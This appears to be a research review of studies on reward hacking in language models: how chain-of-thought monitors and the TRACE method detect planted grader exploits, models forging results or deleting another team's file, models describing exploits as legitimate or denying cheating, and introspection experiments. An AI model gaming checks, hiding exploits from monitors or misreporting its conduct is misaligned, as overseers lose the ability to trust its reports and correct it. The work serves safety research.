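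*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose reasoning people could partly read. The model alternates between proposing one second of driving and predicting, in an internal code, how the surroundings would change, then uses all the proposals and predictions to choose its final path. The proposals use the same vocabulary of actions as the final path, so an observer could draw them on a map and measure how far the car departs from them, much as Taylor and colleagues subtracted people's reported aim from the direction of their hands. People can't read the predictions, though, so the map would show which paths the model had proposed but not why it chose one over the others.

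## Whether language models mention the scoring flaws they exploit

Language models that solve maths and programming problems usually write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer, before giving the answer itself. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader, as the game-playing agents did, and it gets the same reward whether or not its chain of thought mentions the exploit.

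Researchers can plant a scoring flaw themselves, train a language model until it exploits the flaw, and then read what it writes. This way they don't have to work out the model's strategy first, as they do with driving models.

### Planting a flaw and checking that the model uses it

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on about 24,000 maths problems or 900 programming problems. They trained each model with one of four planted flaws.

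| Task | Flaw in the question | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer stands in front of the question, like a problem number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Programming | The prompt includes the solution, and tells the model not to use it and to admit it if it does | Any program containing the word "else" counts as correct |

The researchers also trained models on the same tasks without the flaws. They classed a model as exploiting the flaws once it earned more reward than its counterpart trained without them.

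A model that exploits flaws may still solve some problems properly, so each answer needs its own counterfactual test. For flaws in the question, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the original answer as an exploit if the model now failed. This is stricter than removing the hint, because a model that copies hints might still solve an easy problem without one, but a wrong hint will mislead it. For flaws in the grader, they regraded the same answer with a sound grader.

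The chains of thought often looked like genuine attempts to solve the problem. In one problem, a horse earns carrots by moving around a chessboard, and the planted "problem number" was 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then added a sentence concluding that the maximum was 0. When negative numbers counted as correct, a model derived n = 22 and answered −22.

### Measuring how early the model can get the reward

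Wang and colleagues' detection method, TRACE, relies on the fact that exploiting a flaw is usually easier than solving the problem. The length of the chain of thought does not reveal this, because a model can write a long derivation of an answer it already has. TRACE instead measures how much of the text the model needs:

1. The model writes its full chain of thought.
2. The researchers cut the text off at several points.
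3. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately and score the answer with the flawed grader. In maths, they take the average of five answers. In programming, they use one program and record the share of tests it passes, or 1 if it triggers the planted flaw.
4. They plot the reward against the share of text kept and calculate the area under the curve.

If p is the share of the text kept and R̂ is the flawed reward, the score is:

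$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R} \mid \text{first } p \text{ of the chain of thought}\right] dp$$

Suppose the cuts come after each fifth of the text. A model that doesn't use the hint might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while a model that copies the hint earns 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Averaging the five values gives rough scores of 0.36 and 0.96. The method flags any answer that scores higher than the model's average score from before reinforcement learning.

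For comparison, the researchers used a monitor, a second language model that reads the question and the full response and judges whether the solution is genuine. They did not tell it which flaw they had planted. They measured both methods by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters, tested on problems with and without the hint.

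| Task | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | nearly 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

The programming result is striking because the prompt included an instruction to admit using the solution. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in maths when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a hint, a setup closer to how a real flaw might enter a large dataset.

In maths, the monitor mostly detected exploits from logical errors in the working. It did worse at monitoring larger models, whose working was better. Larger monitors did better, though one with 72 billion parameters was only slightly better than one with 14 billion. All the monitors came from a 2024 family of models, so a current one might detect more exploits.

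The researchers also tried using TRACE to find an unknown flaw. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. Their prompt had already told the model that exploiting cases typically have hints at the start of the question, which weakens this evidence.

### Where TRACE should fail

A high score shows that the model could get the reward early, but this can happen without an exploit. A model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or solve an easy problem before writing anything. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, which raises all its scores. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring that increase on questions known to have no flaw, but they did not test this.

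TRACE can also miss exploits. If the model already exploited the flaw before reinforcement learning, its starting average will be too high to serve as a threshold. TRACE would also miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the honest solution. One of the smallest programming models stopped writing a chain of thought, so TRACE and the monitor had nothing to examine. The researchers expect the score to become less reliable if developers train models to lower it.

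### Prompts that state the exploit

TRACE can show that a model did not need its written reasoning, but not what it relied on instead. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tried to get a description of the exploit by improving a model's instructions instead of its weights. In their method, one language model attempts the tasks. A more capable model reads the attempts and their rewards, then proposes a new system prompt, the instructions that the first model receives with every task. The method keeps the new prompt if it raises the reward.

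They tested this on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it.
- **Delusional ideas.** Users asked whether a false or far-fetched idea was true. The model earned reward for agreeing, but only if notes on earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI too much.
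- **Word puzzles.** The model had to solve a puzzle and then list possible faults in its solution. The grader read the list, so admitting a fault could cost reward.

The optimized prompts were often blunt. One instructed the model to look for code that checks the answer and, if it found any, to choose the answer in the code regardless of the facts. With that prompt, the model followed 98% of the wrong hints.

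Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train the same model on the same rewards. For each response that exploited a scoring flaw, a judge model looked for a stated intention to exploit, either in the optimized prompt or, for the model trained by reinforcement learning, in the chain of thought. Among models that exploited often, the optimized prompts stated this intention more consistently than the chains of thought in all three tasks.

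The gap was widest in the word puzzles. At similar rates of exploitation, the exploit was stated in the prompts in 93% of cases and in the chains of thought in 1%. However, the optimizing model had been asked to look for exploits and write them into the prompt. Without that request, the rate for prompts was 32%, based on a single run. In the multiple-choice task, the request made almost no difference.

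For the delusional ideas, the size of the gap depends on the judge. Among the models that exploited most, the original judge found the exploit in 45% of the chains of thought. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a different judge would have found it in about 75%, which is still lower than the percentage for prompts. The two judges disagreed on 18.0% of chains of thought across all three tasks but on only 4.2% of prompts. Chains of thought are often ambiguous. In one, the model wrote that the user believed the answer was A and that it needed to understand why. It then answered A, but never wrote that it did so because of the user.

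### Why the prompts are clearer

The optimizer can change only the prompt, so if the model would not exploit the flaw on its own, the prompt must contain something that makes it do so. Reinforcement learning can instead store this behavior in the weights. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without writing anything first, so the model could leave the exploit out of its chain of thought without lowering its reward.

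There is also direct evidence that the stated instructions caused the behaviour. When the researchers had a language model delete those instructions from the prompts, exploitation fell and performance on the intended task improved.

A prompt doesn't need to mention an exploit that the model already uses without being told to. In an earlier version of the word puzzles, the model rarely criticized itself under any instructions, so the optimized prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. A few prompts also produced exploits without stating them.

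An optimized prompt is also not a self-report, because it describes a strategy that the reward favours, and a model trained separately on that reward may have learned a different one. To narrow this gap, Biddulph and Carroll gave the optimizer responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning and asked the optimizer to write instructions that would reproduce them. These instructions still describe the model from outside, like the summaries that language models wrote of game-playing agents, but researchers can test them by prompting a model with them.

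Prompt optimization is most useful for finding flaws in a task before training on it. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so searching through prompts can miss some of what training would find.

### Exploits justified in the open

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that models often do write about their exploits. The benchmark gave 13 models from four developers longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and read and write files. Automatic rules identified exploits from a log of these actions, and a manual check confirmed 94% of the flagged runs.

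Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Among models with a visible chain of thought, 72% of exploiting runs contained an explicit rationale. In one task, an agent that had to extract certain records from a large log noticed a folder that the instructions had not mentioned, and reasoned that looking there first would be much more efficient. In another task, an agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. In its chain of thought, the agent described this as prioritizing a valid submission given the time available.

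Neither rationale calls the action cheating, but both describe the action clearly enough for a monitor to notice it.

The exploits in the two studies need different amounts of reasoning. A model can follow a hint in a single step, but to forge a result that passes a check, an agent has to find the check, read it and work out what will pass, and the agent does much of this in text.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in one set-up. They rewrote the hint as a calculation, for example 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn the exploit, but it wrote out the calculation and the monitor could catch it. Biddulph and Carroll likewise expect prompts to have no particular advantage when an exploit is complex.

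The need for reasoning probably explains much of the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways. Thaman tested finished models without training them on the flaws, and a rationale is easier to find than a stated intention to exploit. The other 28% of exploiting runs show that a model can complete a complex exploit without justifying it in writing.

### Recognizing an exploit but misdescribing it

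A model may fail to mention an exploit because it does not recognize the behavior as one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open-weight models on programming problems, using a grader with three known flaws. One flaw let a submission end the test program early and still register a pass. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one.

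In one experiment, language models read synthetic documents about scoring flaws before reinforcement learning, and the prompts did not mention reward hacking. A judge model then sorted the chains of thought that accompanied exploits.

| Model | Acknowledged the exploit | Left it out | Presented it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
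| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The reward depended on passing the tests and on the format of the reasoning, not its content. The models left their exploits out of the reasoning even though they were not rewarded for concealing them.

The amount of reasoning an exploit needs does not fully explain these differences. Llama and Gemma mostly ended the test program early, which takes one line of code, while the larger Qwen model mostly wrote an extra file. But the smaller Qwen model also came to end the program early, and it acknowledged its exploits as often as the larger Qwen model did.

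In a separate experiment, the prompt described the flaws, and the researchers trained each model separately with different instructions about them. When asked to exploit the flaws, the smaller Qwen model acknowledged 98.7% of its exploits. When told that only dangerously misaligned AIs would exploit them, it still learned to do so but acknowledged only 1.7% of its exploits. It presented 61.2% as legitimate, for instance as a safeguard against cheating. Gemma acknowledged 89.9% of its exploits under the same instructions.

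The researchers then checked whether the smaller Qwen model had forgotten what the tricks were. In multiple-choice questions, it identified them as reward hacks both before and after training. It also correctly answered open-ended questions about someone else's submission. But when asked about a solution it was considering itself, it sometimes answered that the trick would prevent reward hacking. Training under the prohibition made such answers more common, especially for the early exit.

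This model could recognize the exploit in general and still misdescribe its own use of it. Hu and colleagues call this rationalization. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to accompany its own solutions with text about obeying the rules. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one small model, with 24 answers to each kind of open question. The questions were also about an action the model might take rather than one it had taken, so the answers do not show what the model's internal activity represented when it exploited the grader.

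Written justifications can also develop without further training. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues passed code that exploited a scoring flaw along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, each of which saw examples from the previous one. Over six handovers on hard problems, the agents defended the early exit in their code comments more often and more persuasively.

### Asking after the exploit

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and questioned them afterwards about cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

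A model that denies cheating may have failed to recognize the cheating, or it may have recognized it and given a false answer. One way to find out would be to show the model a record of the same run and present it as another agent's work. If the model identified the cheating there but denied it in its own run, a failure to recognize cheating could not explain the denial.

### How often current models cheat

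The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

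| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, as well as exploiting a grader. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The rates measure how often agents cheat, not how often they admit it, so a model with a low rate still may not reliably admit it when it cheats.

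Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts, for example by looking up published solutions. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. In Kouremetis's audit, strict instructions not to cheat reduced the rate across all attempts from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models sometimes cheated more when told not to.

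Difficult tasks seem to encourage cheating. Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) gave coding models 20 problems from large open-source projects after removing every copy of the answer from their environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks but exploited 1.8% of the harder versions. That increase is too small to be conclusive for one model, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

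The test environment also affects how often agents exploit scoring flaws. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

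## Language models asked to predict their own behaviour

A developer could ask a model beforehand how it would behave, rather than questioning it after it has cheated. This would be most useful for situations that are too expensive or dangerous to test. But the developer learns something about that particular model from its answer only if the model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Philosophers call this privileged access. For example, people have privileged access to their own hunger, which others must infer from their expressions or words.

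A model's correct description of itself does not show that it has privileged access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence does just as well.

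### A model against a rival trained on its behaviour

In an early test, reported in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the real prompt and compared the model's answer with its prediction.

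Without special training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. They gave GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, the same amount of training on questions about Llama. On new types of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

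Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed the model's behaviour but included no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions partly followed the change, which is evidence that the model has some access to its own behaviour.

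The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For instance, they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, probably because a model cannot compose a whole story internally before writing the first word. By simulating itself, a model would also learn what it would do but not why. The researchers point out that anyone can get the same information by running the prompt.

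The advantage disappeared on a question closer to safety, which was whether Llama would change its answer under challenges such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models that had not been trained to predict their own behaviour. It compared the models' answers to questions about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. It controlled for similarity between models and found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

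### Predicted rates and measured rates

Developers usually care more about a model's tendencies than about details of a single answer, such as its second letter. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with measured rates on nine tests, covering behaviours such as demographic bias, reward hacking, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries from six laboratories.

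One of the tests measures sycophancy using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions in a subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for that subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

The researchers also asked the model to predict its switching rate for each subject. In the simplest version, the model read a short description of the situation and said how many times out of 100 it would switch. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 for every subject. In a version with more information, the model saw the actual exam questions and the user's objections and predicted what it would do in each case. The researchers then averaged these predictions.

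They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here y_i is the measured rate for subject i, ŷ_i is the predicted rate, and a bar marks an average over subjects. The score r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It ignores the overall level, so a model that predicted half the measured rate for every subject would still score 1. If a model gives the same prediction for every subject, r is undefined and the researchers count it as 0.

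Llama scored 0.20 when it saw the actual questions. The average of the other models' measured rates, which requires asking Llama nothing, scored 0.37.

### Taking the self out of the question

The table shows scores averaged over all nine tests. The first column of scores is for models' answers about themselves, and the second is for the same models' answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The third is for the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

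| Information given | About itself | About AI agents in general | Others about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The score of 0.24 shows that the model's predictions track its behaviour to some extent, but this appears to come entirely from knowledge that applies to other models too, rather than from self-knowledge. An exam question that makes one model give in to the user will often do the same to another, so a model that can recognize such questions can predict itself and other models equally well. Asking about AI agents in general tests for this shared knowledge, and those predictions scored 0.28. The difference between the two scores is too small to show that the general question works better.

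The 0.35 is harder to interpret because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. The average might therefore beat a single model even if each model's answers contained some information specific to its own behaviour. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers, taken separately, fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. They correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

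A model's answers about AI agents in general fit its own behaviour only slightly better than they fit other models' behaviour. This answers the objection that the model might use itself as the example, which would hide its self-knowledge. If it did, its answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better.

Blandfort and Pawar also showed models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest, which raised the score to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models tested, scored 0.28 when given the same rates. The useful information was in the rates, and the tested models had no advantage in using them to predict their own behaviour.

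### Was there anything to know?

Noise in the measured rates does not explain these low scores. With only 20 questions per subject, each rate depends partly on luck, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest attainable score, called the noise ceiling, by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and checking how well they agreed. The ceiling is the square root of that agreement, so an agreement of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. They excluded cases where the agreement was below 0.5. Even with the exact questions, the typical prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling.

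The scores would also mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing individual to report. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to one model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. This share is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself beyond what other models' behaviour reveals, because some of the variation may have no cause that a model could report.

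The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions and 0.10 for reward hacking, so failure on those tests is weak evidence about self-knowledge. It was about 0.97 in a test where the model acts as an airline service agent and customers demand things the rules forbid. Self-predictions with the exact material scored 0.11 in that test, but the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, and each score was based on seven situations.

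The bias test, which gives better evidence, had models decide matters such as loans and parole for applicants who differed in demographic details. The model-specific share was about 0.76. The models had all the information relevant to each decision, yet they scored 0.26 both when predicting their own behaviour and when predicting that of AI agents in general.

The model may have a little self-knowledge. Its self-predictions made with exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could predict. Careful reading of the questions could also produce this correlation without self-knowledge.

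### Flattering answers

On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

They recommend the general question as the less biased one, but its average error from a description alone was slightly larger, at 27 percentage points compared with 25 for the question about the model itself. Answers to the general question overestimated some rates and underestimated others, which brings their average bias closer to zero. For reward hacking, its answers were 31 points too high on average, while answers to the question about the model itself were 2 points too low.

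The models' wrong predictions may reflect deliberate misreporting rather than ignorance, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% once the description stated that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. The researchers also asked some models only how many actions on a list they would take, so that no answer admitted to any particular one, but this did not improve the predictions. Slang that presented misbehaviour as normal raised one model's score to 0.47 on a test of misuse, but did not help the others.

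### Larger models and more training

The study did not detect any advantage for frontier models in describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but twelve entries are too few to rule out chance. Predictions made with the exact questions showed no such trend.

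Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. The training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

They suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. When a model processes one prompt, its internal activity already contains what it is about to write, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate across many situations is not present in the activity for any one of them, so the model would have to memorize it as a separate fact.

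If this is right, a model that cannot predict how often it gives in to users might still report correctly what made it give in on one occasion. The study does not test this, because it compares rates and includes no questions about the causes of individual actions. A model might also predict its rates perfectly without being able to report what caused them.

### The sum of 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and compares that process with the model's own account of it.

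The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit exactly. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

The schoolbook method is a correct way to add these numbers, so checking the explanation for mistakes could not have revealed the error. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but learned to do arithmetic directly, without such text.

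The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model may have done some carrying in the part the method missed. The researchers found no sign of this, however, and the two paths were enough to account for the answer. This single example from a fairly small model shows that a model can lack access to a calculation it has just performed correctly, but not that models never have access to their internal activity.

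### Noticing an inserted concept

A newer kind of experiment looks for such access by putting something into the network's activity and asking about it. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the procedure, which is called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activity on text about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activity on neutral text. The difference is a vector v that represents the concept.
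2. Tell the model that a researcher can insert "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. In the trials with an insertion, add the vector to the activity h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Nothing in the text shows whether Lindsey has inserted a concept, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the production models Lindsey tested reported one.

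In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be invented, since the experiment confirms only that the model detected the vector and identified its concept.

Correctly naming the inserted concept doesn't by itself show that a model has recognized anything in its own activity, because adding a bread vector makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is. To report that something has been inserted, however, it needs some internal signal that its state is unusual.

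Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts to test separately whether two large open-weight models could detect that a concept had been inserted and whether they could name it. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an insertion in 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. If the model had partly recognized the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them, but 74.8% of the 4,733 were "apple".

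In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a visible clue by making its previous turn just the concept's name. This improved naming more than detection at every layer, which further suggests that the two depend on different processes.

Part of the apparent detection is a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an insertion in another model as in itself. At a layer where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own insertions more often than it made any of these other claims, so the tendency does not explain the whole effect, but Lederman and Mahowald found clear evidence of detection only at some layers.

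### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the process inside Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in the network's activity with a tool similar to the sparse autoencoders used on robot models. They found a group of patterns in later layers, called gates, that push the model to answer "No" by default. An inserted concept activates many weak patterns in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer that it detects something.

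Interventions support this account. When the researchers inserted a concept but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs with no insertion, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on many of the same gates, which would explain how a model can detect an inserted concept without being able to name it.

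The version of Gemma trained only to predict text could not detect insertions. It reported an insertion in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, whose developers had published every stage of training, reliable detection appeared when training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers began.

Later training may also teach models to deny what they could report, so their default answers can understate what they can detect. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding a single trained vector to the network's activity raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false reports.

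The models in these experiments therefore have some access to their own activity, but they can mainly report that it has been disturbed, in a way that would not happen in ordinary use. A learned strategy, such as adding numbers by two parallel paths, is part of the network's normal activity, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would probably miss it, however well the mechanism worked. To test whether models have access to learned strategies, other researchers have trained a known tendency into a model and then asked the model about it.

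## Models with a known tendency, and training them to report it

In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a trained model (train it further) on new examples that show a tendency but never describe it. They then ask the model about itself in a fresh conversation that contains neither the examples nor the model's earlier choices. The researchers can check the answer because they trained the tendency themselves. An unusual tendency is also hard to guess from general knowledge.

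Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this design in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). One of their models learned to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, it answered "Risk-seeking" when they asked how it chose between lotteries. Another model learned to write code with security flaws, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* quotes its description of itself: "The code I write is insecure."

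A model's description of itself can also change when later training changes its behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example sometimes makes a model harmful in general. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after such fine-tuning, and as less harmful after further training had improved their behaviour. The pattern was strong in models trained on trivia questions and weaker in models trained on code, which often answered with code or other irrelevant text.

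### A single direction is enough

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers add to a trained model while leaving its original weights alone. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how small an adapter can be and still produce correct self-descriptions. The smallest kind, called rank-1, changes the output of a layer from Wx to:

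$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

Here x is the layer's input, W is its original weights, and α is a fixed scale. Training sets the two lists of numbers a and b. Because a · x is a single number, the adapter can only change the output along one direction, b, by an amount that depends on x. The researchers also tried adding a fixed direction without an adapter.

They used the two tendencies above and a word game, in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word without saying it first. The table shows the share of the model's answers about itself that counted as self-aware.

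| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One fixed direction | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The directions for risky choices and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers used one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of answers were self-aware. Training had therefore not activated a general ability in the models to describe themselves.

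A modest explanation of these results is that the direction represents something like risk, which would make risky options more attractive and also make the word "risk" more likely when someone asks the model what it prefers. This counts as access, because the same internal state shapes both the choice and the report, but the model need not represent the tendency as its own. Asking the model about someone else can help to show whether it does. If it also came to describe the average investor as risk-seeking, its answer would not be specifically about itself.

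### Five forbidden ingredients

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients with substitutes, such as olive oil for butter. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that its recipe left out. Agarwal then asked each version four questions about 100 new dishes.

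| Question (shortened) | Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? | Leaves out all five | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| What would a professional chef use? | Includes at least one | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| What would a traditional chef use that you would avoid? | Number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which ones? | Names at least one | 65.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

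Both kinds of training taught the model to avoid the ingredients, but the trained models could hardly name them. The answers about chefs suggest that the models had learned to suppress the words themselves, whoever was supposed to be cooking. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble naming garlic as something it avoids. Reinforcement learning impaired the model more, probably because its reward depended only on the absence of five words, while the imitated recipes still contained a lot of ordinary cooking knowledge.

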